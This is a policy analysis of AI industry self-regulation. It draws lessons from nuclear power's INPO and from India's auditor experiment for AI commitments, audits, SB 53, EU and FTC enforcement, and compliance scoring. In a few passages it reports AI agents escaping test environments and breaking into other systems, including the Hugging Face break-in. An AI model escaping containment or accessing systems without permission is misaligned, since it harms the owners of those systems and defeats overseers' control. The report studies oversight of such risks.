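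In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of earlier studies and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. At most, these studies support the conclusion that the profit motive did not make reactors less safe and may have made them somewhat safer.

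These sales cannot explain the improvement that David and colleagues found, which came a decade earlier. They could explain part of the rise in output to 91 per cent, for which INPO often gets the credit. INPO membership cannot explain any gap that opened between the reactors that were sold and those that were not, since both groups belonged to it.

The nuclear evidence gives some support to David Sacks's argument that commercial pressure makes companies careful. INPO's Jeff Place said that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). David and colleagues estimated that the 27 plants with significant improvements together saved $48 million a year on replacement electricity. INPO was asking operators to prevent events that were already costing them money. This fits the contrast between accidents and pollution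 in the chemical industry.

### What INPO did not prevent

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had been leaking through a cracked nozzle for years and had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. In one place only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the highly pressurised coolant. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

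INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams must have visited while the leak was getting worse. It keeps its grades confidential, so the public has no official record of how it rated Davis-Besse. The government's inspectors also missed the hole. One of INPO's main jobs is to pass on lessons from one plant to others, but an NRC task force later concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up on the lessons of earlier leaks at other plants.

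In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the Davis-Besse plant to close for inspection by the end of the year, but it let the operator continue until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision. Because owners lose money whenever a reactor stops, they have good reason to prevent breakdowns, but also reason to delay inspections that might find problems.

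This kind of corrosion does not show up in the usual statistics either, because the reactor keeps running. Outage statistics had already missed a serious flaw at Three Mile Island. Of the 47 plants David and colleagues studied, the one with the lowest risk of unplanned outages before the accident was Three Mile Island's other reactor, which had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the accident.

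INPO's critics include the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. According to the oil spill commission, the group said that INPO and the NRC had inspected some plants without enough rigour or scepticism. The group also questions whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO's board consists of utility executives, who have a reason to be strict because they all want to avoid an accident, but who also share an interest in the public not finding out about problems.

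### The reactor startups that have not joined

INPO now faces companies that do not see membership as a condition of doing business. Dozens of firms, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho reported in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme to have joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would supervise very small reactors.

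Refusals to join INPO are not yet widespread. Every utility that runs a nuclear plant was still a member, eleven reactor suppliers had joined, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven others. Many of the startups are also years from generating electricity. But a startup that stays out would be a free rider in Lenox's sense. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers who have not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability are more likely to regard INPO as red tape.

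Trade secrets are another obstacle. Place told Gallier that the developers understandably want to protect their designs, which was not a problem for utilities that bought similar reactors and sold power in different regions.

The NRC, meanwhile, is planning fewer inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the startups stay out of INPO, this argument will not apply to them. The plan is also risky for existing plants, because INPO's influence at Peach Bottom depended on a regulator that was willing to act.

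If some companies run reactors outside INPO for several years, researchers could compare their records with those of members for the first time. They would have to account for selection effects and very different reactor designs, so the first results would be hard to interpret.

### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Simpson and colleagues base their case for AI industry consortia on regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories from aviation and nuclear power. This evidence can show that safety improved after a consortium began work, but for nuclear power it cannot separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. It is more useful for identifying what INPO had that an AI consortium would also need.

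| Condition | American nuclear power | Frontier AI | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident threatened every operator | A catastrophe probably would, but lesser failures may help rivals | Partly |
| Few, similar operators | 26 utilities in 2010, with similar technology and little competition | Perhaps five to ten leading companies, in fierce competition | Few, but not similar enough |
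| Agreed measures of good operation | Output, shutdowns, radiation exposure | None in general use | No |
| Strong regulator | Can inspect plants and revoke licences | No equivalent in the United States | No |
| Insurance | Operators' own insurer uses INPO's grades | Cover for small and medium failures only | Barely |

Trout thinks the AI industry faces the risk of a disaster like Three Mile Island, a rare and highly publicised event that could turn the public against every developer. That is plausible, since many people already distrust AI. But a utility in Ohio gained no customers from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whereas users of an unreliable chatbot can switch to a rival within minutes. AI companies therefore share an interest in preventing catastrophes but have much less reason to help each other avoid ordinary failures.

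Trout adds that a group of developers may be dangerous even if all of them mean well, because only one of them has to make a mistake. If five companies each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 41 per cent. Sharing test results would reduce that chance, which gives developers a reason to cooperate even when their reputations are not at stake.

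**Few, similar operators.** Few companies develop the most advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, because the most advanced models need huge and visible computing facilities. This assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Getting the chief executives into one room, at least, would be easier than it was for INPO.

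AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO's peer inspections. Ellis lists the nuclear industry's lack of trade secrets, lack of competition and nearly identical technology among the reasons other industries have struggled to copy INPO. A third of an INPO inspection team comes from other utilities and joins only for that visit. Under the same system, an AI company would have to let competitors study the methods it most wants to hide, and antitrust law might also limit what the companies could agree on. Inspectors who don't work for any developer would avoid much of this problem, but they would know less about how a leading company runs in practice.

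Ellis may overstate how alike the nuclear plants were. David and colleagues describe many of them as one-of-a-kind, even where the reactors had the same design, and the industry was badly fragmented before 1979. INPO helped create some of the common practice that people now cite as a reason for INPO's success. An AI consortium might also help create common practice, but only if its members first gave it access.

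INPO can grade plants partly because operators agree on what counts as good performance. Everyone in the industry accepts, for example, that a reactor that scrams seven times a year is doing worse than one that never does. AI developers still disagree about which risks need a threshold, and their test results are hard to compare.

A better equivalent of the scram would be a minor failure that happens often enough in ordinary use to be counted and is related to the disasters people fear. AI companies could count, for example, how often a model gets round a restriction or reaches a system it has no permission to use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Ortega's proposal that developers should decide in advance which events they must report. Deciding in advance matters because a company can improve its figures by raising the threshold for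 an alarm. David and colleagues considered whether nuclear operators had done this, and thought it unlikely because the NRC closely watched the automatic settings.

AI differs most from the nuclear model in lacking a strong regulator. The US government has intervened abruptly, as when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend a model in June 2026, but it has no body that licenses developers, inspects them routinely and knows their work well. If an AI version of INPO found problems like those at the Peach Bottom plant, it would have no regulator comparable to the nuclear industry's to call. The oil spill commission considered a strong regulator decisive for offshore drilling, and insisted that an industry body could only supplement government oversight.

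The Frontier Model Forum is still very far from resembling INPO, according to Trout. Its stated mandates do not include inspection. Some AI companies now have outside assessors working inside them, but each of these companies has made its own arrangements.

Insurers have begun to cover small and medium failures of AI products. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and a catastrophe might well exceed that. He therefore proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a jointly owned insurer that would also inspect them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not pay for the research.

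His case rests partly on the fact that Three Mile Island's owner had ordinary liability insurance when the reactor melted down, and that safety improved after the operators set up their own insurer. But INPO was founded and the NRC became stricter in the same period, so the history does not show that joint ownership of the insurer caused the improvement. The operators' insurer also covers damage to their own plants, and an accident that harms the public will usually have wrecked the reactor first. A model that helps someone make a weapon does its developer no such damage, so an AI insurer would have to price harm to third parties, which is much harder.

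Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many people reject such comparisons altogether. According to Hatz, their main objections are that AI has countless uses, is software that is hard to detect, and changes quickly, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its dangers.

Several of the objections apply mainly to nuclear weapons and treaties. Private companies also run most American nuclear plants, and before 1979 their managers did not act as though they agreed about the danger. The objection about software is stronger. INPO can inspect a plant because it stays in one place under one operator, but anyone can run a model once its developer has published the weights. An AI inspectorate could check how a company decided to publish, but could do little about what happened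 afterwards.

The speed of AI development is also a serious difficulty. INPO visits a plant every two years, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period, so a grade for a particular model would soon be out of date. But INPO also examines whether staff report mistakes, whether managers act on bad news and whether training works. These practices change more slowly than a company's products.

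## Whether outside audits and legal penalties improve compliance

Outside certification did not measurably reduce emissions under Responsible Care, and INPO's inspectors needed a federal regulator's backing at Peach Bottom. In an experiment in India, auditors reported far more honestly when the companies they inspected neither chose nor paid them, which helps explain why audits often disappoint. AI developers have begun to give outsiders much better access, but they still choose the outsiders themselves. Regulators can now penalize companies for some broken promises under several laws, but they have only started to do so.

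### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, an auditor may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report.

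In practice, plants could buy a favorable audit report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

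The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
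3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits were inaccurate. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent of readings above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

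Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

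The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. For example, a well-paid auditor could still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, and rechecking would achieve less if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work.

The plants also had reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. If it had never punished anyone, honest reports might have changed nothing. The auditors were also measuring known pollutants against legal limits, and AI auditors mostly cannot make comparable checks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to choose and pay auditors than about how much an AI audit could find.

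### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studies American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the EPA, and the paper examines which of them kept that promise.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. These results are compatible because a plant that volunteers probably already means to improve, and regular inspections keep it from slipping, whereas a plant that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away.

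The third result is that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise, so self-regulation was least effective where it was most needed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on good intentions where companies have them but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat evidence because nobody assigned plants at random to make promises or face inspections. Regulators choose which plants to watch, and plants that expect to do well may be more willing to make promises. Still, the result about surveillance fits what happened in nuclear power. American AI developers face no comparable routine inspection.

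### The Joint Commitment and its first deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out its four promises. Each company will:

1. Put in place robust controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to stop the models getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
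2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. It agreed dates with the companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

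There are no compliance results yet because the first deadline has not passed. In January anyone will be able to count how many companies have named an auditor, a check that the undated White House commitments of 2023 did not allow. But the published dates do not include one for finishing an audit, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

The companies also choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomes this, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that it is the weakest part of the arrangement. The six companies could end the practice without the government licensing that he fears. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors and have a second firm repeat a random share of the checks. However, few organisations know how to evaluate frontier models, so there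 would be few auditors to choose from.

The promise to empower an internal team may matter as much as the one about auditors. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is right, staff saw the problem but lacked the authority to get it fixed.

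OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, and some evidence suggests that it uses its powers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

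The campaign finds this encouraging but does not know when or why the delays happened. It sees the events around the Hugging Face break-in as a warning that oversight may not be independent enough. The public learned of the two requests only because of a trial involving Sam Altman. Under the Joint Commitment, the reports also go to the board committee, so outsiders may again have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what the committee did with them.

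### What outside assessors can see and publish

Most outside checks of AI companies have tested their models. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests it arranged for GPT-5 included hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Testers can learn a lot about a model this way, but not whether the company follows its own procedures.

AI companies have gradually given METR more access. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's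 answers to more than two dozen questions.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. This informal contact could be the most valuable part of the deal, because a worried employee is more likely to mention a skipped test in conversation than to put it in a report.

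In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works inside OpenAI within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can see | What the outsider can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Nearly what an employee can see | Anything, except that Anthropic may redact narrow categories |
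| Anthropic: middle tier of evaluators | More than a narrow review requires | Results, without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic: lowest tier, including SecureBio | What a narrow review requires | Results, with Anthropic's permission |
| OpenAI: four assessors | What falls within the agreed scope | Results, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Joint Commitment: auditors | Not specified | Not specified |

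Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built. METR is allowed to tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. OpenAI can remove "confidential" information, which is potentially a much broader category because a company can treat almost any internal document as confidential.

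In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for the company's risk thresholds. When METR described how OpenAI had followed up, it referred to differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, asked it to remove this reference. METR said that its conclusions did not change, but readers would need to compare the two versions to judge whether OpenAI had acted on the advice.

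A delay can do more damage than a redaction. If an assessor finds a serious fault a week before a launch but publishes two months after the launch, customers and regulators cannot react in time. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the timing depends largely on whether assessors feel free to refuse.

Anthropic has so far given its generous terms only to METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic could therefore withhold an unfavourable finding about biological weapons, although METR's staff might come across it and report it.

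*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not take away, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those company employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

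Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. That change answers part of the complaint, but the rest still applies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors. METR could lose its access if it wrote a harsh report, even if no money changes hands.

Anthropic's criteria for independence include a rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Such rules are worth having, but Gujarat also had rules about auditors' independence. Behaviour there changed because plants lost their power over auditors' future work and someone else repeated the measurements. The second change would be fairly easy to copy. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and another group could recheck a sample of its findings at each. That would also address the worry about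 friendships better than trying to find experts who know nobody in the industry.

### How California can enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a company is managing catastrophic risks or complying with its framework.

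SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework binding, but the state does not decide how much risk is acceptable. The law lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as thresholds and safeguards, and the company writes the content. The company may also change the content if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can legally rewrite a commitment that it would otherwise break.

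A million-dollar penalty is small for companies of this size and would hardly deter a developer tempted to skip a pause as costly as OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. A public finding that the developer had broken its own safety rules might deter it more, especially if customers or people suing the company could use the finding.

The first prominent allegation came within weeks. Fortune reported in February 2026 that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High risk for hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording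 was ambiguous.

The dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI shows how much harder it is to enforce a company's own rules than a pollution limit. The two largely agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised in a commitment it wrote itself.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports that the complaint alleges a violation of a Californian law against unauthorised computer access and appears to invoke SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so private plaintiffs must rely mainly on other laws. Neither the complaint nor The Midas Project's accusation is a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53.

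The federal government may try to weaken state laws of this kind. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but a company that expects a court to strike the law down has less reason to fear its penalties.

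### European law and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives these companies a recognised way to show they comply. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the duties.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies another way. Under the safety chapter, a company with a model in the top category must write a safety framework, carry it out and give it to the EU's AI Office. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised at Seoul, may have to write one for regulators, although the public might not see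 all of it.

European penalties are much heavier than California's. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has not yet announced a violation by Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies it is looking at most closely. It plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, The Next Web reported in October. If they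 are right, European law would not cover some of the incidents that most alarmed the companies.

### Broken promises as consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has previously treated false claims about a voluntary scheme as deception. In 2014 it settled with 14 companies it had accused of falsely claiming to take part in a programme for protecting Europeans' personal data.

The FTC's first case against a company over a broken promise usually ends in an order to stop, and the serious fines come if the company breaks the order. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million because its privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser violated an earlier settlement with the FTC. An AI company could therefore break a safety promise once and pay little, but it would then be under an order that made the next breach expensive.

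In August 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement giving its view of how the law applies to AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed aims, because consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. This concerns what a chatbot tells its users and does not settle whether the FTC would treat a missed safety test as deception.

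The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the investigation seems to cover much more than distorted answers. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas are part of an investigation and do not establish that either company deceived anyone.

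It is doubtful that the FTC would enforce the Joint Commitment. Customers rely less directly on a company's promise to the president about internal controls than on a privacy setting, so the agency would probably find it harder to show that breaking the promise misled consumers. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Courts could give the commitment some force without the FTC. Londoño suggests that they might come to treat it as the industry's customary standard and apply it even to companies that never signed it. That would cover the newcomers that a voluntary pledge leaves out, but only after someone who was harmed had sued and won.

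### Whether penalties make companies promise less

A company that can be punished for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. This objection applies particularly to SB 53 and the FTC, because both hold a company to what it chose to say. A developer that promised nothing specific would face little risk of a penalty under either.

The timing of the weakened pause commitments gives the objection only limited support. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, but it mostly cited competitors and thresholds that were hard to apply. Companies could see regulation coming, so the law may have had some influence before it existed, but competition explains these changes at least as well.

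The separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic now keep for their legal duties offer better evidence that lawyers may be keeping the most ambitious promises away from the penalties. Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's document is weaker than its voluntary policy, as one would expect if that were happening. The separation may not fully protect the companies, since SB 53's ban on false statements and the FTC's powers can both extend to claims made elsewhere.

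In other cases, legal duties have led companies to write more down. Five developers, for example, published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. On this evidence, it is less clear that the law has made companies promise more, because a fuller document can still contain weaker commitments, and OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a company can benefit from ambiguity in its own wording.

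Lawmakers could reduce companies' incentive to promise less by setting a legal minimum, such as an outside test before every major release. They would lose some of the flexibility that Londoño values, and they might choose the wrong minimum. Gujarat's regulator had an easier task because it already knew which pollutants to limit, and plants could not raise their own limits in response to more honest auditors.

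## What the available data cannot show

Duflo and colleagues could tell that Gujarat's new audit system worked because they had readings from similar plants under the old system. Nobody has a similar comparison group for AI companies. Researchers have mostly worked from what the companies chose to publish, which limits what they can conclude about whether the companies keep their promises, which company is safest and whether the promises make any difference.

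### How much the compliance scores leave unknown

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point when they found no public evidence that it had kept part of a promise. For the security of model weights, the companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, leaving out the three that Palantir received by default. Suppose that all 8 points are sound and that nothing is known about the other 40:

- If the companies did none of the work behind the 40 missing points, they kept 8 of 48 parts of the promise, or 17 per cent.
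- If they did all of it without publishing anything, they kept 48 of 48, or 100 per cent.

True compliance could be anywhere in that range, though neither extreme is likely, since a company has commercial reasons to guard its models but may well have neglected some of the precautions it promised. The score doesn't support the claim that AI companies mostly fail to protect their models from theft. It also can't show that OpenAI, with two points out of three, guards its models better than Meta, with none. Even the 17 per cent relies on what the companies wrote about themselves.

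The problem is smaller for some other commitments. A company that promised to publish a report and did not has broken its promise, so the 64 per cent score for public reporting needs no such range. Bug bounties are an intermediate case. A company could run one by invitation only, but it has little reason to hide a programme that depends on outsiders. Information shared with governments is harder to judge because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies may not be free to disclose it.

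The same calculation for all eight commitments gives a compliance rate between 50 and 91 per cent. Excluding commitments that did not apply, the companies earned 221 of 445 points. Of the 224 they missed, 40 were for public reporting and count as real failures. The other 184 are unknown, and counting them all as earned gives 405 of 445. The upper figure is generous, because for some of those 184 points there was evidence, but it was weak. Still, the public record cannot rule out a compliance rate well above one half.

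An inspector with access to internal records could narrow the range without checking every missing point. If the inspector checked 20 of the 40 missing points on model weights, chosen at random, and found that companies had done the work behind five of them, the best estimate for all 40 would be about ten. That would put estimated compliance at 18 of 48 points, or 38 per cent.

### Companies that do not answer

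The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps by asking companies. The survey for its Summer 2026 index had 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing and the rest about outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The four companies that did not answer have the four lowest scores in the index, averaging 0.58 compared with 1.83 for the five that answered. Companies with poor practices may prefer not to describe them. But a company that does not answer also gets no credit for good practices that outsiders can't see, and companies get credit on one of the 37 indicators just for taking part. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much worse the four companies behave. Answering did not guarantee a good score either, since Z.ai answered and scored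 only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which did not.

### Whether disclosure is growing

These gaps may not close by themselves, because companies have not consistently disclosed more each year. The best evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. That edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

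The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49. The earlier rise had a similar weakness, because much of it came from letting companies submit new information directly to the researchers.

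Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. The index therefore can't show how far transparency has fallen, but it gives no reason to think that disclosure is growing. Only one of its 100 indicators deals with commitments to governments, so even a large rise in scores might reveal little about compliance.

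### Why rankings disagree

IBM scored 95 in the 2025 transparency index, the highest score any company has received. But it scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments, and METR does not count it among the companies that have published a safety framework. OpenAI had the highest White House score but came second to last among the six companies scored in all three editions of the transparency index. These results could all be right, because each group of assessors chose its own criteria.

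Grades also depend on weights, because the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B (3 points) for its own safety testing and a D (1 point) for letting outsiders test its models. If one gives the company's own testing three-quarters of the weight, the grade is 2.5, a C+. If the other gives outside testing three-quarters, the grade is 1.5, a D+.

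A result deserves more confidence when it holds under different criteria. Anthropic came first or second on the White House commitments, in SaferAI's assessment, in the AI Safety Index and among the six companies in the transparency index. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic documents its conduct better than most large developers. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic behaves better, because all four assessments rely heavily on what companies publish or say about themselves. The assessments are also not fully independent, since Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House scores and the transparency index, and the method for the scores was modelled on the index.

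### No baseline and no comparison group

Even a complete record of what the companies did would not show that the pledges caused it. Wang and colleagues counted steps taken since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn a point for something it did before signing. Nobody scored the same companies at the end of 2022, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 53 per cent.

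Companies that did not sign are of limited use as a comparison group. By May 2024 most of the leading American developers had signed one pledge or both. The companies that signed neither pledge include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which operate under Chinese law, and much smaller firms such as Midjourney. There is also no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory that covers both signers and non-signers, so nobody can show that the White House pledge made companies test their models more, or that they would have done the same without it.

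The scores also stop at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues published their search scripts and the reasons for every score, so another team could repeat the scoring for 2026. That would show whether companies now disclose more of what they promised to do, but not why, because California's SB 53 and important parts of the EU's AI Act took effect in the meantime.

### Frameworks that change without a full record

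Measuring compliance over time also requires knowing what each company had promised at each date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 published versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers and traced how individual commitments changed across twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the company had published some account of its changes, and Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of each important change from it.

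| | Share of 392 important changes |
|---|---|
| The account identified the change | 36% |
| The account mentioned only the general kind of change | 34% |
| The account did not mention the change at all | 30% |

Anthropic publishes marked-up versions showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, in February 2026. Zhu counted 86 important changes in that revision, and Anthropic's long explanation did not mention 27 of them even in general terms. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its 2025 framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text without changing the version label, although only two of the replacements changed anything important.

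Companies were more open about improvements than about cutbacks. Their accounts failed to fully identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write the accounts may be keener to describe new measures.

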